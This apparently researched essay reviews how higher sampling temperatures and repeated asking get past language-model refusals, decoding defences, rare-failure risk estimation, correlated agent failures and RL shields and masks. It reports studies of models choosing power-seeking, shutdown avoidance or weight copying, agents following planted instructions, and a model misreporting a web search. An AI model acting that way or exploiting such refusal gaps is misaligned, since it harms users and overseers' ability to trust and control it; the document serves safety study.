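Howard and colleagues tested three Qwen models, three Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B on 2,650 prompts from the benchmarks JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak. A model should refuse 1,300 of the prompts and answer the other 1,350, some of which sound dangerous but are harmless. The researchers recorded each model's greedy answer, then sampled ten more answers to every prompt at T = 1, 1.5 and 2, each with a different random seed. They limited answers to 128 tokens and turned off reasoning in the models that support it. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each answer was a refusal.

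Sampling preserved an average of 96.8% of the greedy refusals at T = 1, 95.1% at T = 1.5 and 91.9% at T = 2, so about two-fifths of the loss at T = 2 had already occurred at T = 1. At T = 2, the figure ranged from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak to 97.9% for Gemma-4-12B on JailbreakBench.

A person who gets a refusal can ask again. The table shows, for each model, the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding that got at least one coherent, non-refusing answer in ten samples.

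| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 multiplied this figure by about 1.5 for Qwen2.5 and by five for Llama. The models were sampled with different truncation settings, so the table does not show which model's training makes refusals most resistant to higher temperatures.

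The lost refusals were concentrated on certain prompts. If every harmful prompt had carried the same 6.2% chance of a non-refusal from Qwen2.5 at T = 2, ten samples per prompt would have produced at least one non-refusal for about 47% of prompts. The actual figure, for a slightly wider set of prompts, was 25.1%. The model is probably close to answering some requests and so unlikely to answer others that ten attempts make little difference.

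Failures also clustered by random seed. At T = 2, the share of WildJailbreak refusals that Gemma-4-E4B preserved had a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points across the ten seeds. With 967 prompts, independent failures would give a standard deviation of at most 1.1 points. This may be because the software used the same random numbers for many prompts in a run, so one unlucky draw changed the openings of many responses at once. Someone who ran the benchmark only once could easily misjudge the model's safety by several points.

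### How much of the change is harmful

Models also refuse harmless requests, so losing a refusal does not always make them less safe. Of the 1,310 prompts that Gemma-4-E4B refused under greedy decoding, the benchmarks label about 183 as harmless. When sampled ten times per prompt at T = 2, the model failed to refuse 500 of the 1,310 at least once. Even if those 500 included every harmless prompt, at least 317 of them were harmful, which is 28% of the 1,127 harmful prompts.

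Sampling can also produce a refusal where greedy decoding would have helped with a harmful request. The preservation figures leave out these gains, but the study also reports each model's overall refusal rate on harmful prompts, which includes them. Averaged over the seven models and three benchmarks, this rate was about three percentage points lower at T = 2 than under greedy decoding. The largest drop was from 88.3% to 78.7%, for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak. Gemma-4-E2B became slightly more likely to refuse harmful XSTest prompts.

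Garbled text probably explains part of Qwen3.8's drop. Howard and colleagues count a garbled output as neither a refusal nor an answer, and up to 7.2% of this model's outputs on WildJailbreak were garbled. Its rate of answering harmless prompts there also fell by about seven points. But the table above excludes garbled outputs, and Qwen3.8's figure in it still doubled between T = 1 and T = 2, so the model did become less reliable at refusing.

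The choice of model can matter more than the temperature. Even at T = 2, Qwen3.8 refused more of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts than Llama did under greedy decoding (78.7% against 73.7%). *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 50 models on 440 unsafe instructions and 20 ways of rewriting them. It found large differences between models, and also found that rewriting an instruction, for example in another language or with technical terms, could noticeably change whether a model complied.

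The definition of a refusal affects the results too. Xie and colleagues count every reply as a refusal unless it gives substantial help with the unsafe request. Howard and colleagues told their human checkers to count any attempt at the request as a non-refusal, along with any reply that the request is impossible. Some of these non-refusals would do no harm.

The judging models may have made the opposite mistake. In a check of 50 answers, they disagreed with the majority of three human readers on five, each time recording a refusal where the majority saw none. If this pattern holds generally, the results miss some lost refusals.

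Howard and colleagues also looked at prompts that a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, between 0.7% and 1.4% of the samples for these prompts were harmful. They consider this a low risk, which may be reasonable for ordinary harmful text, but a 1% chance per try would be far too high for a catastrophic action.

The study does not test agents, for which the risk can be much greater. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls in a task, and at each call a single token with odds of one in 100,000 would turn a safe command into a destructive one. The chance of at least one destructive command is 0.2% at T = 1 and 47% at T = 2. Min-p truncation at 0.1 would remove that token, reducing the chance to zero at both temperatures. Anyone who tests an agent for rare actions therefore needs to report the truncation settings along with the temperature.

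A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer has more chances to make a mistake at a high temperature, but also more chances to notice one. Howard and colleagues turned reasoning off, so their results do not show which effect is larger.

### Checking the greedy answer first

The obvious way to keep a model's greedy refusals is to generate a full greedy answer first, return it if it is a refusal, and sample a new answer otherwise. But this nearly doubles the time for each request that the model does not refuse. Howard and colleagues propose a faster version, refusal-gated decoding, which works as follows:

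1. The model starts writing a greedy answer. After each of the first three tokens, the software compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. The single word "I" passes, because it could become "I cannot".
2. If the text no longer fits any opening on the list, the software discards it and samples a fresh answer at the chosen temperature. It reuses the model's earlier processing of the prompt to save time.
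3. If the text still fits after three tokens, greedy decoding continues. The software returns the greedy answer if it still fits when it ends or reaches the length limit.

The researchers built a separate list for each model, starting with common refusal phrases and adding openings from that model's own refusals. They kept only those that were at least 98% reliable as signs of a refusal.

At T = 2, this method raised the average share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. Asking repeatedly also became less effective, because the model gives the same greedy refusal each time. The share of refused prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten samples fell from 14.5–38.2%, depending on the model, to 1.5–11.9%. For requests that the model did not refuse, the median delay was 2.2% to 4.3%, and at least 98.1% of them still received an ordinary high-temperature sample.

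One variant first uses a classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the model will refuse. When the classifier is confident either way, the software can skip the comparison with the list, which cuts the delay to at most 0.5%.

Most of the remaining failures involve refusals that don't sound like refusals at first. The software missed about 20% of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals, many of which began by changing the subject or objecting to the request. The model usually refused again when sampled, so only about 4% of its refusals were lost. Across all the models, very few of the missed refusals began by agreeing to help.

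The method's main limitation is that it preserves the greedy decision even when that decision is wrong. Under greedy decoding, Llama failed to refuse 26.3% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, and the method adds no protection for those. It also preserves unnecessary refusals. On JailbreakBench, Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6% of the harmless prompts with ordinary sampling at T = 2, but only 68.5% with refusal-gated decoding.

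An older method, SafeDecoding, is meant to change the model's decision instead. It shifts the first two tokens towards the choices of a second model with extra safety training, then lets the original model continue as usual. Howard and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama at T = 2.

| Prompts | Refusal-gated decoding | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused: JailbreakBench | 92.3% | 99.7% |
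| Harmful, refused: XSTest | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| Harmful, refused: WildJailbreak | 75.7% | 93.4% |
| Harmless, answered: JailbreakBench | 86.4% | 33.9% |
| Harmless, answered: XSTest | 86.5% | 56.2% |
| Harmless, answered: WildJailbreak | 91.9% | 70.9% |

SafeDecoding refused far more of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts even though the model wrote everything after the second token at T = 2, which is strong evidence that the opening matters. But it also refused many harmless requests, which would make a general assistant frustrating to use. That may be acceptable in a system that handles only a few very dangerous subjects. Neither method is nearly reliable enough for preventing catastrophic actions, since even an average of 98.3% loses about one refusal in 59.

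### Developers that have removed the controls

Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately weaken the refusals of open models by changing their decoding settings. Many recent commercial models no longer let users change these settings. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, requests to Claude Opus 4.7, later Opus models and Claude Sonnet 5 produce an error if they set temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Anthropic recommends that developers guide the model through its instructions instead.

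Other companies have made similar changes. Google ignores all three settings for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and plans to return an error for them in future model generations. Its *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* also lists them as ignored. According to Moonshot AI's *Models overview*, users cannot change Kimi K2.5's temperature, and its top-p is fixed at 0.95.

Whether OpenAI lets users change sampling settings such as temperature depends on the model and on whether it is reasoning. GPT-5 mini accepts only a temperature of 1, according to an error message that a user quotes in *GPT-5 models*, a discussion on the company's developer forum. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another discussion on the forum, reports that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning is switched off.

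Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended a temperature of 1 for a reason unrelated to safety. Lower values could make the model repeat itself or perform worse, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. The evidence on refusals, by contrast, concerns temperatures that are too high.

Fixing the temperature prevents users from raising it to 2, but it also prevents developers from lowering it to zero to make an agent take its most probable action every time. If the fixed temperature is 1, a harmful output with a probability of one in a million after training keeps that probability on every request. Users can also still ask the same question ten times, which got past 3% to 17% of refusals at T = 1 in the tests on open models.

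Anthropic notes that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models, so losing the setting reduces repeatability less than might be expected. Howard and colleagues also found that their software did not always produce the same greedy text twice with open models, because the result could depend on what it had stored from earlier requests.

Developers may not notice that a setting has no effect. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the sampling settings for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Anthropic's own interface would return an error. An engineer who sets the temperature to zero as a safety measure and sends the request through OpenRouter could therefore believe that the agent is always choosing the most probable token when it is still sampling.

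Companies can also add protections that do not depend on how the model samples. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes separate classifiers for cybersecurity and biology that can decline a request. But anyone who downloads an open model can choose any temperature and truncation method and leave out such classifiers, so its developer controls only the probabilities set in training.

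## How small the remaining probability has to be

An engineer can reasonably treat a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful action as zero for a robot that faces the dangerous choice 300 times in its working life, since the total risk is 0.03%. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, consider the opposite case, in which more than a billion people run agents continuously. Even a failure probability of one in a billion could then produce many failures. Deciding whether such a risk is acceptable requires estimating a probability that is hard to measure.

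### What a clean test shows

If a model fails with probability p on each try, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) calls this the rule of three. A thousand clean runs show that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, but they cannot rule out a rate of one in a thousand. A model with that rate would pass all thousand runs 37% of the time. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes three million clean runs, and a single failure among them would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in a million.

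The rule assumes that the tester notices every failure. If an automatic grader misses a fifth of them, the limit rises to 3.75/n. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. If 3,000 runs consist of 100 attempts at each of 30 prompts, and each prompt either always or never causes a failure, the limit is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, warn that seeing no failures in a test does not mean the failure rate is zero. They cite a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 runs, which by the rule of three is compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.11%. They also trained a small model to avoid a particular security flaw in its code. Two thousand runs of the original and retrained models usually found no failures in either, so it took a few hundred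 thousand runs to tell whether the training had helped.

Testing each prompt only once can miss many harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1. With that many samples, a grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. However, the study's grader flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so such errors probably explain only a small part of Llama's figure.

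### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from each test query by measuring how close it came to causing a failure. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad answer if the model answers each query once:

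1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the worst-query risk is only 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

The forecast extends the pattern in the riskiest test queries to a larger number of queries:

1. Estimate each test query's elicitation probability p and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the fraction of all queries that would score at least as high. With 1,000 test queries, S is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 1/100 for the tenth highest.
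3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through these ten points.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives a score of −(log n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws tends towards one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail falls exponentially, so the logarithm of S is approximately a straight line there. They call this the Gumbel-tail method.

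Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by a constant factor. For example, the line might give an elicitation probability of one in a million for the top 1% of queries and one in 10,000 for the top 0.1%, so −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 6.1 and then 4.1, so the forecast worst-query risk is 0.2% for 10,000 queries and 1.7% for 100,000.

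To test the method, the researchers had a Claude model without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each query, they calculated the probability that a model would give a specific harmful answer. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The log-normal baseline in the table fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. Log errors are in powers of ten.

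| Measure | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Aggregate risk, average log error (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method is clearly better, especially at avoiding underestimates, which would give a developer false confidence. But a log error of 1.7 means being off by a factor of 50. The method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the remaining forecasts must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average.

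Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, standing instructions that give a model a role, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two actions in various scenarios. One action sought power, avoided a shutdown, or copied the model's weights or important information elsewhere. The average error in the forecast probability of the worst choice was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test set has made the bad choice more likely than not, and in those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points. These figures combine all three kinds of action, and a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it would do with real tools.

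The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it does not cover users who adapt their attacks to the model. It also relies on only ten points, which may not extend far enough into the tail. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, but a real deployment could involve millions of times as many.

### Later measurements

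*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. It measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and for all eleven models the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a line fitted to common kinds of prompt cannot predict a rare kind that the test set lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred.

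They also built a gridworld in which 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. About 86% of test sets of 96 layouts would contain no such layout, while a deployment of 1,920 would contain about three. Training the agent to make its worst case easier to forecast reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold and improved its worst performance. But this training used thousands of layouts, including the rare kind, so it would not help with a danger nobody had thought to include.

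In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave by having it write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of those measured after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. The model used a browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, and the rate was 35.2 per 100,000 replies instead of the predicted 1.7. Even with about 700,000 real conversations, the researchers could reliably notice a new type of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least 0.003%. They acknowledge that a catastrophe occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

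To measure rarer failures, testers need a way to make them common enough to count. Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the change that safety training made to a model's token probabilities, continuing past the original model until failures are common. They measure the failure rate there and extrapolate back to the original and safety-trained models. With about 1,000 graded runs, they could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities down to one in a billion by sampling from an altered model and correcting for the alteration. They tested this on two small models and mostly artificial events whose true probability they could check. Both methods measure only failures that the tester has already defined, so the team behind ROME would have had to think of cryptocurrency mining before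 they could use either method to estimate its probability.

### Expected cost or a limit on probability

Deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes a rule as well as a probability, even when the probability is known exactly. One approach multiplies the probability by the harm and compares this expected harm with the benefit. Another sets a limit that the probability may not exceed, whatever the benefit. The table applies both approaches to three imaginary agents. Each task is worth $20, and the limit is one in a million per task.

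| Failure | Probability per task | Harm | Expected cost per task | Verdict by expected cost | Verdict by limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfiled documents | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $0.50 | Accept | Reject |
| A company's records destroyed | 1 in 2 million | $100 million | $50 | Reject | Accept |
| A regional disaster | 1 in a billion | $10 billion | $10 | Accept | Accept |

A single limit for all failures makes little sense because, as the first two rows show, it bans a minor nuisance and allows a ruinous loss. A defender of limits could set stricter ones for more serious harms, but would still need some estimate of the harm.

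The third row is a problem for both approaches. If the agent performs ten billion tasks, it will cause ten regional disasters on average. The agent still passes the expected-cost test, because the tasks earn $200 billion and the disasters cost $100 billion. That reasoning works for an insurer that can pay for its losses out of its gains, but it fails if one disaster ends the deployment or kills people whom no later profit can compensate. Giving a catastrophe an infinite cost does not help, because every option with any chance of catastrophe would then be equally bad, whether the chance was one in ten or one in a trillion.

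For irreversible harm, a limit on the total probability over the whole deployment is therefore more sensible than either test applied task by task. Keeping the chance of a regional disaster below 1% over ten billion tasks would require a probability of about one in a trillion per task. Expected cost remains useful below that limit, where it can show which of the remaining risks are worth reducing. (A limit on the average of the worst outcomes, like the one in WCSAC, takes some account of both probability and harm.)

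### When copies fail together

A limit for the whole deployment depends on whether copies of the model tend to fail together. If 10,000 copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day, the expected number of failures is 0.01 a day. If the copies fail independently, one fails about every 100 days, and two very rarely fail on the same day. If they all share one weakness, failures occur on only about one day in a million, but all 10,000 copies fail at once.

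Copies that fail independently and copies that fail together have the same expected cost only if harm is proportional to the number of failures. Suppose one failure costs $1 million, but 10,000 simultaneous failures cost $1 trillion because no working system is left to take over. The expected cost is then $10,000 a day with independent copies and $1 million a day with copies that fail together.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had pairs of agents work in sequence on a total of 18,000 tasks. When the two agents were copies of one model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Failure rates were near 40%, so that figure would have been only 25% if the copies had failed independently. Some of the overlap could arise because the second copy received the first one's work, but the overlap was significantly smaller when the second agent used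 a different model. The experiment does not show whether one-in-a-million failures overlap as much.

A shared situation can also make different agents fail together. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) examined public records of agents that encountered an attacker's planted instruction while working on different tasks. It reports that, on average, one planted instruction produced the same external action in 84% of the agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that adding more agents does not diversify away a shock that hits all of them.

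Using different models helps, but it does not make failures independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and this agreement was higher among more accurate models. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had various coding agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Even so, a majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

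These results matter for any safety case that multiplies probabilities. If an agent attempts a destructive action once in 1,000 tasks and an independent checker misses one such attempt in 1,000, the chance of an undetected attempt is one in a million per task. If the checker is a copy of the agent and misses 90% of the attempts, the chance is 900 in a million.

### What would justify a threshold

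A developer who proposes a threshold should state how many times the agent will face the dangerous choice and what total risk is acceptable. For a billion choices and a total risk of 1%, the threshold is about one in 100 billion per choice. Confirming that by direct testing would take 300 billion runs without a catastrophic action.

Such a threshold is much easier to set than to verify. The value gap that a softmax policy needs grows only logarithmically as the catastrophic action is required to be rarer. But verifying a probability of one in a billion takes three billion runs without the action, compared with three million for one in a million.

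Direct tests can support a threshold of one in a million if runs are inexpensive, the test situations match real use and the grader rarely misses a failure. For lower thresholds, a developer needs indirect estimates, and should first check the estimation method against direct counts of more common failures in the same model. The estimate should also leave room for error. If a forecast could be 21 times too low, as the worst one for GPT-5.4 was, it would have to be below one in 21 million to support a threshold of one in a million.

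A developer who relies on a second safeguard should also measure how often both fail at once, using attempts that the agent is known to find tempting or difficult. These measurements don't cover situations unlike any of the tests. For a threshold of one in 100 billion, the most convincing evidence may be that the agent lacks the access needed to cause the harm.

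## Whether dangerous actions can be ruled out without losing exploration

A designer who sets an action's probability to exactly zero does not need to measure how small it is. A Shannon entropy bonus never produces an exact zero, but the designer can block the action from outside the policy or use a different entropy that allows zeros. The agent can still explore its other actions. The hard part is choosing which actions to exclude, because a mistake can leave a dangerous action available or permanently rule out a good one.

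### Action masks

An action mask marks which actions the agent may take in each state. It replaces the score of every forbidden action with a very large negative number just before the softmax. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) give an example with four actions that each have a probability of 25%. When they replace one score with −100 million, that action's probability drops to zero and the others rise to 33% each. They also prove that the agent still learns from a correct gradient, as long as training uses the same masked probabilities as action selection.

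A masked action is never taken, whatever the reward or the training temperature. With an entropy bonus, the best masked policy is also the best policy under a KL penalty whose reference policy is uniform over the permitted actions and gives all others zero probability.

A mask can also add to the safety effect of an entropy bonus. The fence in Massiani and colleagues' grid was in effect a mask, and it led the agent away from the edge because the squares there offered fewer moves. But masks can conflict with SAC's automatic tuning of alpha. If a mask removes one of nine actions in every state, the policy can no longer reach the usual entropy target, so alpha keeps rising until the agent chooses almost at random among the other eight. The engineer has to recalculate the target from the number of permitted actions.

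Masks can preserve exploration much better than penalties do. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a simplified strategy game, where most possible orders are invalid. On the largest map, usually only two of the 576 squares held a unit the agent could command. With a mask on the choice of units, agents learned the task on all four map sizes. With a penalty for invalid orders, they learned it only on the smallest map, and even there they earned nothing when the penalty was 1 point per invalid order.

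Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They trained agents to play Craftax, a game in which the player must find staircases to descend through a dungeon. An agent without a mask learns not to descend where there are no stairs. Because its network uses the same weights in every situation, it also becomes less likely to descend where there are stairs. The probability of descending at a staircase fell from one in 43 to below one in 10,000 and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames of play. An entropy bonus limits how far this probability falls but does not prevent the decline.

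The same spillover could improve safety, because an agent penalized at one cliff may become more careful at others. A masked agent doesn't learn this caution. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask from a trained Craftax agent, its average return fell from 45.6 to −0.9. The agents in the strategy game handled the removal better, but on the largest map they gave about 150 orders per game to squares without a usable unit. Neither result would have been acceptable if the forbidden actions had been fatal instead of wasteful.

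Zabounidis and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict which actions were valid, and its predictions were 99% accurate. With these predicted masks, the agent had a return of 43.2. A 1% error rate is acceptable in a game, but it is far too high when the mask is the only thing preventing a catastrophe.

The negative number in a mask has to be large enough to keep forbidden actions very unlikely at the sampling temperature used. Zabounidis and colleagues use −20 in one training calculation, to keep the result finite. If the best action scores zero, a forbidden action with a score of −20 has a probability of about two in a billion at a temperature of 1, but about one in 22,000 at a temperature of 2.

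### Shields

A mask can list actions that are dangerous in themselves, but some actions are dangerous only because of what must follow. A shield deals with these by checking each action against a rule about the future. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe an agent that controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank, which must never overflow or run dry. The open valve lets in one to two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could then fill it.

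Software builds a shield by treating the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the worst inflow and outflow the model allows. It finds every state from which the controller can obey the rule forever, and permits only actions certain to lead to another such state. The states it finds form a worst-case version of the viability kernel.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule during or after training, however badly it has learned. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model of the environment could otherwise break the rule. The model can be rough, but it has to include everything that might happen. If a valve could stick open and the model left this out, the guarantee would not cover the resulting flood.

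A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace any unsafe choice. An engineer can add the second kind to an agent that is already trained. But if the agent receives the reward for the safe replacement, it has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action and may come to depend on the shield. The engineer can penalize unsafe proposals instead, so that the agent learns from them without carrying them out. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still make unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on.

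These requirements have limited the use of shields. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) reports that building a shield takes expertise in formal methods and substantial work on the model, and it extends the software tool Tempest to make this easier.

### Shields when some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to failure, however unlikely the failure is. On a public road, where every manoeuvre carries some risk, it might block almost everything. Designers can instead set a limit on the probability of failure, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always enforce such a limit and also leave every safe policy unrestricted.

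The proof uses a small example. An agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has one safe action and one unsafe action that always causes a failure, and the designer accepts failure in up to half of all episodes. An agent that takes the unsafe action only in the left room stays within the limit, as does one that takes it only in the right room. A shield that never interferes with either agent has to permit the unsafe action in both rooms, so it cannot stop an agent that takes it in both and always fails. To enforce the limit, the shield has to interfere with an agent that was already within it.

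Many existing shields block only actions that raise the risk by more than a certain factor. Heck and colleagues show that an agent can still take several permitted risks that together exceed the limit on total risk. They propose shields that account for the agent's earlier choices and gradually permit more actions while still guaranteeing that the agent stays within the limit, but these can need large records of past behaviour. When an action could be catastrophic, a shield that is too strict is usually better than one that is too lenient.

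In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which outcomes each action can have but not how likely they are. Their software estimates a range for each risk as the agent explores and regularly rebuilds the shield. If an action's estimated risk ranges from 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one permits it.

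In one task, an agent earned rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes despite a penalty for crashing, because the frequent rewards outweighed the penalty. The adaptive shield reduced this to 3.9%, but the average reward also fell, from 30.4 to 8.3. A shield that used the true probabilities allowed a higher average reward of 19.9, with a failure rate of 4.5%. In another task, the agent had to choose between two long roads. Shields that calculated the risk over 75 steps or fewer let it take the more dangerous road, where it failed 40% of the time, while a shield that calculated the risk over 100 steps kept it on the safe one.

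A cautious shield can also stop exploration. It blocks actions the agent hasn't tried often enough to judge, so the agent never collects the data that would show some of them to be safe. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted all exploration to permitted actions, agents in two of the five tasks missed better routes. Their usual method therefore ignores the shield on 5% of steps and picks at random from all actions. If one of four actions were fatal, the agent would have a 1.25% chance of taking it on each step, which makes the method unsuitable where a single failure is unacceptable.

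Other methods keep the guarantee but rely on different knowledge. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds shields from samples of how the environment behaves. These shields are safe with high confidence and allow higher returns with more samples, but somebody has to collect the samples safely. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model of the environment. Its guarantee depends on how accurately a neural network estimates the risk, and such estimates are usually poor early in training.

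### Entropies that allow exact zeros

Masks and shields need someone to describe the danger. A sparse entropy instead lets the agent's own value estimates decide which actions to exclude. Tsallis entropy, named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis, is a more general measure than Shannon entropy. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) gives it as

S(π) = k × [ 1 − Σ π(a)^q ] / (q − 1)

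With k = 1, Tsallis entropy approaches Shannon entropy as q approaches 1. With q = 2 and k = 1/2, it is half the probability that two independent draws from the policy give different actions. Its slope at zero probability is then finite, unlike that of Shannon entropy, so a large enough difference in value can outweigh it.

For a single state, the task is to maximize Σ π(a) Q(a) + (alpha/2) × [ 1 − Σ π(a)² ]. The same calculus that produced the softmax policy now gives

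π(a) = max( Q(a)/alpha − τ, 0 )

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the sparsemax policy. Suppose alpha = 1 and three actions score 1, 0.8 and −3. If only the first two have positive probability, then (1 − τ) + (0.8 − τ) = 1, so τ = 0.4. The third action's score is far below 0.4, so its probability is zero.

| Score | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.4% | 60% |
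| 0.8 | 44.6% | 40% |
| −3 | 1.0% | 0% |

The third action would get a positive probability only if alpha were above 7.8. In general, sparsemax excludes any action that is worse than the best one by alpha or more. A finite penalty can therefore rule out a known danger completely, which is impossible with a softmax policy. The robot at the cliff with alpha = 4 would walk along the edge 75% of the time and inland 25% of the time, and would never step off. (The same alpha encourages less randomness with this entropy than with Shannon entropy, so part of the difference comes from a weaker bonus.)

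Sparsemax also scales better to large numbers of actions. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* shows that the entropy term can reduce a sparsemax policy's reward by at most alpha/2 in a single choice, however many actions there are. A softmax policy can lose up to alpha × ln(n), where n is the number of actions. With alpha = 1 and 1,000 actions, these limits are 0.5 and 6.9 points.

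### When a zero is a mistake

The formula uses estimated values, which may be wrong. Suppose the third action is really worth 5 points, but the agent rates it at −3 after bad luck early on. A softmax agent still tries it about once in 100 choices and can correct the estimate. A sparsemax agent never tries it again, so the estimate changes only if experience with other actions changes it. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (2022) notes that methods that learn values with sparsemax typically do worse than those using Shannon entropy, because they often explore too little. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* lists the automatic pruning of bad actions among the benefits of Tsallis entropy, but an agent with wrong estimates can prune good actions too.

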